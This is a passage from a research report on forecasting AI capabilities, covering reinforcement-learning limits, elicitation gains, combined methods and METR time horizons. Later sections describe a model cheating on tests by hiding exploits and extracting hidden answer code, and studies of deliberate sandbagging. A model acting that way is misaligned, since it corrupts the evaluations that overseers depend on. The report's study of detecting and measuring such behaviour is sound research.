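In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute the limit for reinforcement learning itself. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. Yue and colleagues used shorter runs and left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake its base model.

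The dispute is partly about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem with any number of attempts. No experiment can establish that, because every experiment tests a finite number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct answer. The practical question is whether reinforcement learning can make a model reliable at something the base model almost never does.

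Evidence from 2026 suggests that further training can sometimes help a model find solutions it almost never produced before. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues mostly confirmed the earlier pattern, in which trained models solved more problems in one attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model very rarely solved, training raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues found something similar in chess. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to choose moves it already preferred on easy puzzles, while on hard ones it could also raise the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never chosen. It made some wrong moves more likely as well.

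A model can solve a wider range of problems after training without having learned anything new. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 1%, it will almost certainly solve the problem within 1,024 attempts, even if it uses a solution that the base model could already produce. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model chooses its existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems it solves within a fixed number of attempts.

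They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question, but 16 answers are too few to show that the base model never used those strategies. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked more closely at 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. In a random sample of new reasoning steps that a human had confirmed, nine out of ten also appeared somewhere in the base model's answers.

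*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) proposes that longer training may teach a model behaviour that shorter training does not, because the result depends on how many groups of attempts contain a success that uses the new behaviour. With a success rate of one in 10,000 and groups of 16, about one group in 625 contains a success. A run with 1,000 groups would contain one or two successes, probably too few to learn from, whereas a run with 100,000 would contain about 160. If this is correct, both sides could be right about their own experiments. A developer can estimate the number before training, but the paper tested the idea in a small artificial setting, and its formula failed for model sizes and learning rates outside the range used to fit it.

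Other training methods make rare successes less of an obstacle. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned new programming procedures through training that first rewarded partial progress and later required a fully correct program. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two models that had been fine-tuned differently. The model that already had the separate component skills learned to combine them, and it still outperformed its earlier version when both were given many attempts. The other model had practised the combination directly, and reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. A developer who tests a base model only on whole tasks could therefore miss abilities the model is close to acquiring.

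On balance, Yue and colleagues seem right that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a base model can already do. But the base model may show an ability too rarely for any practical test to detect. A developer that finds no successes in 1,000 attempts can't conclude that training won't produce the ability, especially if the training is long, gives partial credit or starts from a model that has the right component skills.

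### Using the base model to predict the result

Pass@k can still help to rank models, even though it is a poor upper limit. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from various stages of pre-training and found that those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that, among fine-tuned versions of a model, pass@k with a large k is a better guide than the ordinary score to which will do best after reinforcement learning. Repeating the same fine-tuning data can keep raising the ordinary score while the model overfits and has less left to gain from reinforcement learning.

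A developer's earlier models may be more informative still. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) studied problems that two small base models solved in at most about 10% of attempts. Separate reinforcement-learning runs tended to raise success rates on the same problems. Existing post-trained checkpoints were better predictors of which problems would improve than measurements available without any such training. So a developer that has already post-trained one version of a base model can probably use the results to predict where the next version will improve.

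All these measurements require a base model, so developers can use them to decide whether to begin reinforcement learning but not whether to pre-train the model. Testing a base model a few hundred times per problem usually takes far less compute than a long training run.

### Predicting reinforcement learning before pre-training

Before pre-training, the developer has neither the base model's pass@k nor any part of its reinforcement-learning curve. The developer also can't assume that a smaller model's curve will apply, because the ceiling can differ between models. Khatri and colleagues found a ceiling of 61% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 71% for the larger Scout. They leave a law connecting pre-training with reinforcement learning to future work.

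Shen and colleagues have since fitted one, using chess because the experiments would cost too much with large language models. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Most of their runs stopped long before levelling off, so they replaced the sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

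$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of reinforcement-learning compute, C_ref, and B is now the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute. Both depended on pre-training. A model's pre-training loss predicted its score at a given amount of reinforcement learning, and B rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. As with token budgets, a developer who assumes that a newer model will gain no faster than the last one could therefore underestimate the newer model.

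Because pre-training loss is predictable, the two laws together can predict a model's score before it is trained, from its planned size, data and reinforcement-learning compute. Developers need such forecasts before committing to a large run, but the chess sweeps used at most 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of pre-training, less than a millionth of a run at 10²⁶ FLOP. A check with a 1-billion-parameter language model and mathematics text showed the same pattern, though at only one model size.

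A developer could repeat the experiment with its own small language models, training each with several different amounts of reinforcement learning. The law would still cover only tasks that a program can mark. The developer might well be able to forecast a model's progress in hacking, which moves it towards the upper edge, before it could forecast progress in alignment research, which moves it towards the lower edge.

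## How do separate gains add up over a model's lifetime?

Someone who steals a model's weights can combine a better scaffold, a larger token budget and further fine-tuning, and later add methods that did not exist when the model was released. To forecast the total effect, a developer has to convert these different gains to a common unit and judge how much they overlap. The most direct attempt suggests that new elicitation methods are worth about a tenfold increase in training compute every year. But that rate depends heavily on a guess about the overlap, and later experiments have found that some pairs of methods strengthen each other while others work against each other.

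### A common unit

Ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more on a translation test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore convert each gain into the training compute that would have produced it. Suppose a model trained with compute C gets a higher score once somebody applies an elicitation method. If the same kind of model would need compute C′ to reach that score without the method, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is

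$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

In their toy example, a method improves the score as much as five times the training compute would, so its CEG is 5.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments of their own. On GSM8K, for example, a 6-billion-parameter model that wrote 100 answers and submitted the one a trained checker rated highest did better than a 175-billion-parameter model without the checker. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was more than 26. They sorted methods like this one into five categories.

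| Category | Example | CEG | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | Fine-tuning at 0.1% of training compute |
| Prompting | Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times the inference compute |
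| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through a tree of possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times the inference compute |
| Solution choice | A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on GSM8K | Fine-tuning at 0.05%, and 200 times the inference compute |
| Data | Fine-tuning a model on its own checked solutions to coding puzzles | Over 22 on a coding test | Fine-tuning at 0.04% |

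Epoch AI's summary, published under the same title, gives a typical CEG of between 5 and 30 on relevant tests. The one-time cost was always below 10% of the pre-training cost, and often below 0.1%. Most methods didn't change the inference cost, but a few raised it about a hundredfold.

These values describe older models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and newer models already get much of the gain from their training. Some of the values were probably too high even in 2023. Asking a model to reason step by step had a CEG of about 9 on several tests with PaLM, but only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests with another family of models. One reason for the higher PaLM figure is that the largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was.

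Researchers still use CEG. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies it to the training that turned ordinary models into reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. On three science and mathematics tests, the central estimate was a CEG of about 10, with individual estimates between 1 and 100.

### From separate gains to a yearly rate

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos extended this work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced models. They wanted to know how much more capable a stolen or openly released model becomes as people invent new methods.

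They first gave each method a rough CEG for an "average task". For a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to use a web browser, they put the gain at 20 for answering questions, then multiplied it by two-fifths to get 8, because browsing helps less with other kinds of task.

They then combined the methods within each category. A new method with gain g multiplies the running total by g^c, where c is a guess at how much the method adds to the earlier ones. Among the tools, browsing gave a total of 8. Retrieving similar text largely duplicates browsing, so it had c = 0.2, and its gain of 2 raised the total to 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. Toolformer, with g = 7 and c = 0.3, raised it to about 16.

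To combine the categories, they sorted the five totals from the largest, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and calculated

$$G = C_0 \cdot C_1^{M} \cdot C_2^{M^2} \cdot C_3^{M^3} \cdot C_4^{M^4}$$

The constant M represents how well the categories combine. If M is 1, all the gains multiply in full, and if M is 0, only the largest category counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6.

The calculation below applies their rule to their final category totals, which include methods published up to October 2023, but they did not do this calculation themselves. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so each category contributes the logarithm of its total times its weight.

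| Category | Total CEG | Logarithm (base 10) | Weight with M = 0.6 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 2.23 | 1 | 2.23 |
| Solution choice | 161 | 2.21 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
| Prompting | 45 | 1.65 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 1.64 | 0.216 | 0.35 |
| Tools | 16 | 1.20 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The contributions add up to about 4.7, so the combined gain is equivalent to multiplying the training compute by roughly 46,000. The next table repeats the calculation for the other values of M that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible. Its last column gives their estimates of the yearly rate, from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the total over time.

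| M | Logarithm of the combined gain | Combined gain | Rate (powers of ten per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 1,200 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 3.8 | 5,700 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 4.7 | 46,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.4 million | 1.6 |

Changing M from 0.3 to 0.8 multiplies the combined gain by about 2,000, even with the same estimates for the individual methods. The yearly rate ranges from 4-fold to 40-fold. Lifland and colleagues give tenfold as their central figure but write that they "do not want readers to take this number too seriously". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports a lower, informal estimate by Anthropic that such methods improve efficiency threefold a year.

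These differences matter a great deal to a safety forecast. On the invented S-curve from earlier, which has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at 10²⁵ FLOP, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores about 2% at release. After two years of new methods, it would score 11% at Anthropic's rate, 17% at the lowest rate in the table, 50% at the central rate and 92% at the highest.

### Why the constant is so uncertain

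Lifland and colleagues had very little evidence for choosing M. Their clearest result came from HotpotQA, a test whose questions each require several facts. On that test, the ReAct loop had a CEG of about 4 and LATS had about 400. Together they reached about 1,850, slightly more than the 1,600 expected if the gains multiplied in full. That suggests a high M, but it is a single result, and both methods belong to the same category.

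The inference compute these methods use is a reason to choose a lower value of M. Lifland and colleagues estimate that LATS multiplies inference compute by about 160 and the trained checker multiplies it by 200, so using both in full might take 32,000 times as much compute as a single answer. They meant to count only methods that use up to 100 times as much. Their formula has no separate term for inference compute, so M has to allow for both the overlap between methods and the compute needed to use them together.

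The largest category total, for data, is also hard to reconstruct. It rises from 30 to 134 when a method with c = 0 is added, although such a method should add nothing. Without that jump, the total would end at about 38, and the combined gain with M = 0.6 would be about 19,000 instead of 46,000.

The historical trend may also be a poor guide to a single model's future gains. Researchers usually try new methods on new models, and some of those methods work only on strong ones. An old model would probably gain less from each successive method. People have also spent more compute on elicitation over time, so part of the trend reflects larger budgets. On the other hand, the estimate omits methods whose gains nobody could convert into compute. Lifland and colleagues expected these errors to roughly cancel out but had no measurements to confirm it.

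### Where training compute is a poor yardstick

Lifland and colleagues came to think that the unit itself had serious flaws. A high CEG may only show that extra training compute does little for the task. If scores rise by s points with each tenfold increase in compute, a method that adds Δ points has

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\Delta/s}$$

The CEG of 400 for LATS on HotpotQA comes from a gain of 39 points and an s of 15. If s were 10, the same gain would give a CEG of about 7,900. The figure of 15 came from comparing just two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

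Such estimates can diverge widely, as they did for Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text. Davidson and colleagues used the same kind of straight-line fit to estimate its CEG for fine-tuning alone and for fine-tuning with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer.

| Test | Fine-tuning alone | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
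| OCWCourses (university science) | 67 | 2,400 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions) | 5 | 12 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5 | 6 |

Voting multiplied the gain by about 700 on one mathematics test and by 1.2 on another. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these values implausibly high. The formula can also give values that are too low. On a test called Aqua, where a larger model did worse than a smaller one, it gave step-by-step reasoning a CEG of 0.05, which implies harm, even though the reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points.

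Published gains are also a selected sample. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does best, and they have more reason to compare it with extra training compute when the comparison makes the method look good. Lifland and colleagues lowered many of the values by hand to allow for this, which added more guesswork.

More training compute can't provide some abilities. Browser access, for example, has no meaningful CEG on tasks that require using a website. Conversely, some gaps between models are too large for elicitation to close. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible to make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would limit the CEG on that task to less than 10,000. Their rule, with M = 0.6, gives a total several times higher than that limit.

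Very large gains are impossible to check because the comparison is with a model that nobody could build. For a planned model at 10²⁶ FLOP, a gain of 46,000 corresponds to a training run of nearly 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI points out that there isn't enough data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

The CEG of a method can also change with the size of the model, so a value measured on small models may be wrong for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single number for a training algorithm with a function, f(C), where C is the compute used with the old algorithm. The new algorithm gives the same performance with compute C/f(C). Elicitation has the same problem, since step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more in the results that Davidson and colleagues reviewed.

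For these reasons, Lifland and colleagues tentatively recommend forecasting test scores directly and using CEG mainly for small changes. Their other main request is for experiments that combine methods on one fixed model, which they were surprised not to find in the literature.

### Experiments with combined methods

Testing whether two methods overlap takes four measurements of the same model: with neither method, with each one alone, and with both. If S₀₀ is the score with neither and S₁₁ the score with both, the interaction is

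$$I = S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00}$$

The gains simply add up if I is zero, overlap if it is negative, and strengthen each other if it is positive.

*Humains-Junior* (2025) reports such a test of fine-tuning and a scaffold on a 3.8-billion-parameter model, using 500 factual questions. The model scored 55.0% with neither method, 58.5% with the scaffold, 55.0% with fine-tuning and 72.7% with both. The interaction, meaning the gain beyond the sum of the separate gains, is 14.2 points. A forecaster who added or multiplied the separate gains would have ignored fine-tuning because it had no effect alone, yet adding it to the scaffold produced most of the combined improvement. The test covered one small model and was run by the system's own developers, and the fine-tuning may have prepared the model for that particular scaffold. Still, a developer who tests methods only one at a time could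 miss a large gain.

Gains from other methods can simply add up. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) describes experiments in which Llama 3.1 8B looked up passages from training data and took the most common of several answers (voting). The two gains added up on every task except SimpleQA, a test of factual recall where voting didn't help. The gains probably overlap so little because looking things up supplies missing facts, while voting mostly removes reasoning errors.

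Adding more instructions to a prompt often barely improves results. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested prompts for recognising psychological traits, such as gratitude, in text. Adding a persona, step-by-step reasoning or explanations to a basic prompt never made a statistically significant difference overall, though a few combinations of model and task improved noticeably.

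Methods can also seem different when their gains come from the same source. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several prompting and scaffolding methods with majority voting using the same number of tokens, on mathematics problems and with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten comparisons the method was reliably worse, and in all ten it was one in which the model inspects its own output. One of the methods tested was Reflexion, in which the model reviews its attempt and tries again. Lifland and colleagues count Reflexion under scaffolding and majority voting under solution choice. If both gains come mostly from extra tokens, their rule partly counts the same gain twice.

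This result may not hold for frontier models, since at least one weakness shrank as models got larger. When the smallest model chose among eight of its own answers, it scored 8 to 11 points lower than picking the most common answer would have. For the largest model, the gap was 2 points or less and no longer statistically significant.

The result also depends on what feedback the model gets. In Mirzaei's experiments, the model got no feedback on whether its answer was right. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studied hacking exercises, where an agent can see that an attempt has failed. Revising the prompt after each failure worked better than trying again with the same prompt. It was the most effective of five ways to improve the agent with a small, fixed compute budget, and it raised performance by more than 40% relative to the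 original agent's single-attempt score.

Two of the five methods, fine-tuning and repeated tries, partly worked against each other. Brief fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts improved its results whether it had one try or many. Longer fine-tuning made its attempts more alike, so it gained less from repeated tries. A forecaster who measured the gain from repeated tries on the original model and added it to the gain from longer fine-tuning would therefore have overestimated the total.

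Evidence about stronger models is less direct. Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain from reasoning models, on a logarithmic scale, to the training and half to longer thinking. If the total CEG is 10, each part is worth a factor of about 3. But this estimate can't show whether the two would work separately, because it includes no measurement of long thinking without the training. It compares only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without long thinking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with it. Epoch AI also had to assume that 3.7 was essentially 3.5 with reasoning training.

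In the scaffold-writing experiments, Qian and colleagues found that strong scaffolds corrected overlapping but not identical sets of errors. Combining scaffolds might therefore correct more errors than the best single scaffold, if there is a way to tell which scaffold's answer to trust.

These results are a strong reason not to use one value of M for every pair of methods. A developer can instead measure combinations on its latest models. Testing every combination of five methods takes 32 experiments, which may require too much compute when token budgets are large. A smaller design takes six experiments: one with all five methods together, then five that each leave out a different method. This design suits the upper edge of the useful-but-manageable band, where the best obtainable score matters most, but the developer should also test a few smaller combinations in case two of the methods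 interfere.

Such tests cover only existing methods. To estimate what future methods might add, a developer could take a model it finished two years ago, apply today's methods within a fixed budget, and compare the result with the best score it could get from the model at the time. Repeating this with several old models would show how much more capability people get from an unchanged model each year, without converting the gains into training compute.

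## What if the newest model cannot be measured reliably?

Forecasts of a planned model usually start from the newest measured model, so an error in that measurement carries over into the forecast. The strongest models are now hard to measure because they can do most of the tasks in the tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, METR's estimates of the time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. That range equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

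### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale (one hour and four hours give two hours). If no reliable human time exists, somebody estimates one. The AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

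METR fits these results with an S-curve, in which the probability of success depends on the logarithm of the human time t. The formula can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, and gives a task less weight if the suite contains many similar tasks.

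With a horizon of h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to the fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the model succeeds on 91% of 15-minute tasks, 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 80% at a task length of about 1.2 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human, and the agent usually finishes much faster. The human times are those of somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer. At a 50% success rate, the agent's chance of success still varies from task to task. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

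### Why the estimate loosens at the top

METR needs both shorter and longer tasks to locate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five. In the example above, the model still succeeds on more than a third of 30-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer to show where its success runs out. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, attributes the wide interval for Opus 4.6 to the model solving some of the hardest tasks, which left little to put an upper bound on its ability.

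| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | no single estimate |

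The first four rows are METR's values from January 2026, before a later correction. METR gets the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

Adding longer tasks makes the estimate more precise. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the improvement didn't last long, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

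With so few long tasks, results on very short ones can move the estimate. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes and refitted the curve. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had only improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

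A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. The fitting procedure included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

Other defensible choices would lower the newest estimates further. METR found that using alternative curves reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Using only private tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about seven hours, mostly because that excluded a few machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are also noisy, and it thinks 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for that noise might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon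 by another 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure. Most of these changes stay inside the published intervals, but mainly because the intervals are so wide.

### What an error does to the forecast

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, the forecast for T months ahead is

$$H(T) = H_0 \cdot 2^{T/d}$$

An error that multiplies H₀ by r shifts every later date by d log₂ r months. If the doubling time d is four months, lowering H₀ by 20% delays the forecast by about 1.3 months, and lowering it by 40% delays it by about three. A developer can plan around errors of this size.

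The doubling time is also uncertain, and an error in it has a larger effect on longer forecasts. METR found a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one. Over a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold at the slower rate and seventeenfold at the faster one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites may be measuring slightly different things.

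*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a more basic problem with the trend. It re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's data, the step from GPT-4o (about 5 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about an hour) covers most of that range. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may therefore have been unusually easy to achieve, and a forecaster who extends it from today's much longer horizons could overestimate future growth.

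### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating caused a much larger spread. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

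The table gives METR's estimates under three ways of scoring those attempts. The last column, which is not METR's, shows how long the horizon would take to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, if it doubled every four months.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Wait for a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 15.5 months |
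| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5 months |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given | none |

The estimates range from 11.3 to 270 hours, a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about 18 months. The true spread is larger because 270 hours is only a lower bound on the highest estimate. Even the standard estimate has an interval three doublings wide, or a year.

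None of the three methods measures how well the model would do if it attempted every task without cheating, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability wherever it could have solved the task properly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the numbers robust. It also suspects that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, so a developer could fix the exploitable tasks, reword the instructions and run the tasks again.

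METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.) Relying on this evidence is reasonable for a risk assessment, but a forecaster who accepts or rejects a measurement by its fit with the trend can't then count that measurement as evidence that the trend continues.

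Forecasters could instead extrapolate from GPT-5, the last model that the suite measured well. It came out about ten and a half months before METR's report on Sol. If horizons doubled every four months, GPT-5's 3.6 hours would imply a horizon of about 22 hours by the time of that report, with an interval of about 12 to 49 hours. That interval is narrower than the one from measuring Sol directly. But the method assumes that the trend held, so it would miss a sudden jump in capability, which is what a safety forecast most needs to predict.

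### Longer tasks and tasks of judgment

METR has since extended its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the new results. The update adds tasks that take humans far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

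These figures allow a rough check on Sol's horizon. OpenAI began releasing Astra about ten weeks after METR's report on Sol. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the trend implies about 26 hours for a model from late June. This is close to the 22 hours projected from GPT-5 and suggests that 270 hours was much too high. It is weak evidence about Sol in particular, because the tasks have changed and any one model can be well above or below the trend.

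Models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of alignment research, so a forecaster who uses the working-week figure for the lower edge of the useful-but-manageable band would probably start too high. The figure is a better starting point for dangers that involve checkable tasks, such as hacking.

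### Recovering hidden ability

A model may also deliberately underperform on tests. Like a token budget that is too small, this would make the forecast's starting point too low.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well elicitation works on models with a known hidden ability. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover it fully, and could also bring back abilities on other tasks, even ones locked with a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked, but less dependably.

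Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the ability harder to recover by training the model so that its internal processing broke down without the password. Good prompts still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks.

In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

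That ambiguity matters less for a forecast than for an investigation, because the higher score counts towards elicitable capability whether fine-tuning uncovered an old ability or taught a new one. A developer can therefore fine-tune its newest model on a few solved tasks before using it as a starting point. It should fine-tune its older models the same way, or the trend will mix two kinds of measurement.

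Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations is least effective at revealing a hidden ability when good demonstrations are scarce. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable when the model's ability exceeds that of the people who write the demonstrations. The models they tested hid an ability because researchers had trained them to, so a model that hid an ability for its own reasons might respond differently to further training.

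## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Few published forecasts of AI capability have been precise enough to check, and the main ones were for the end of 2025. They missed scores on programming and hacking tests by 6 to 27 percentage points, and more were too low than too high. The forecasts that assumed weak elicitation had the largest errors. Forecasters were also less accurate about when models would reach dangerous levels of capability than about most test scores.

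### From a release date to a score

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well the best AI agents would perform in January 2026. Because the training compute of most frontier models is private, the researchers started from release dates. They fitted a straight line to predict the best model's Elo rating on a given date. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and pick the better one. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of such comparisons. An S-curve then turned the rating into a benchmark score:

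$$z = ct + d, \qquad y = \sigma(gz + h)$$

Here t is the release date, z the Elo rating, y the score and σ the sigmoid function. The other four letters are constants set by the fit. Suppose the top rating rises by 100 points a year, and each 100 points quadruples a model's odds of solving a task. If the best model today solves a third of the tasks, its odds are 1 to 2. In a year the odds would be 2 to 1, so the forecast would be a score of 67%.

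The researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. They based the low forecast only on results from 17 models they had run in their own simple scaffold. For the high forecast, they added the best scores on public leaderboards.

They had first backtested six methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four roughly equal groups. To predict the scores in each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups. The table shows the errors for the best models in each period. An error of 0.1 means forecasts were typically off by about 10 percentage points, with large misses counting for more. "General ability" is the main combination of benchmark scores that Ruan and colleagues identified.

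| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through general ability | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method estimated a model's general ability from its release date, then used that estimate to forecast its performance. Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo rating instead because nearly all frontier models have one, while many lack comparable benchmark scores. The difference in accuracy between the two methods (0.095 versus 0.082) probably means little, because each period had so few leading models.

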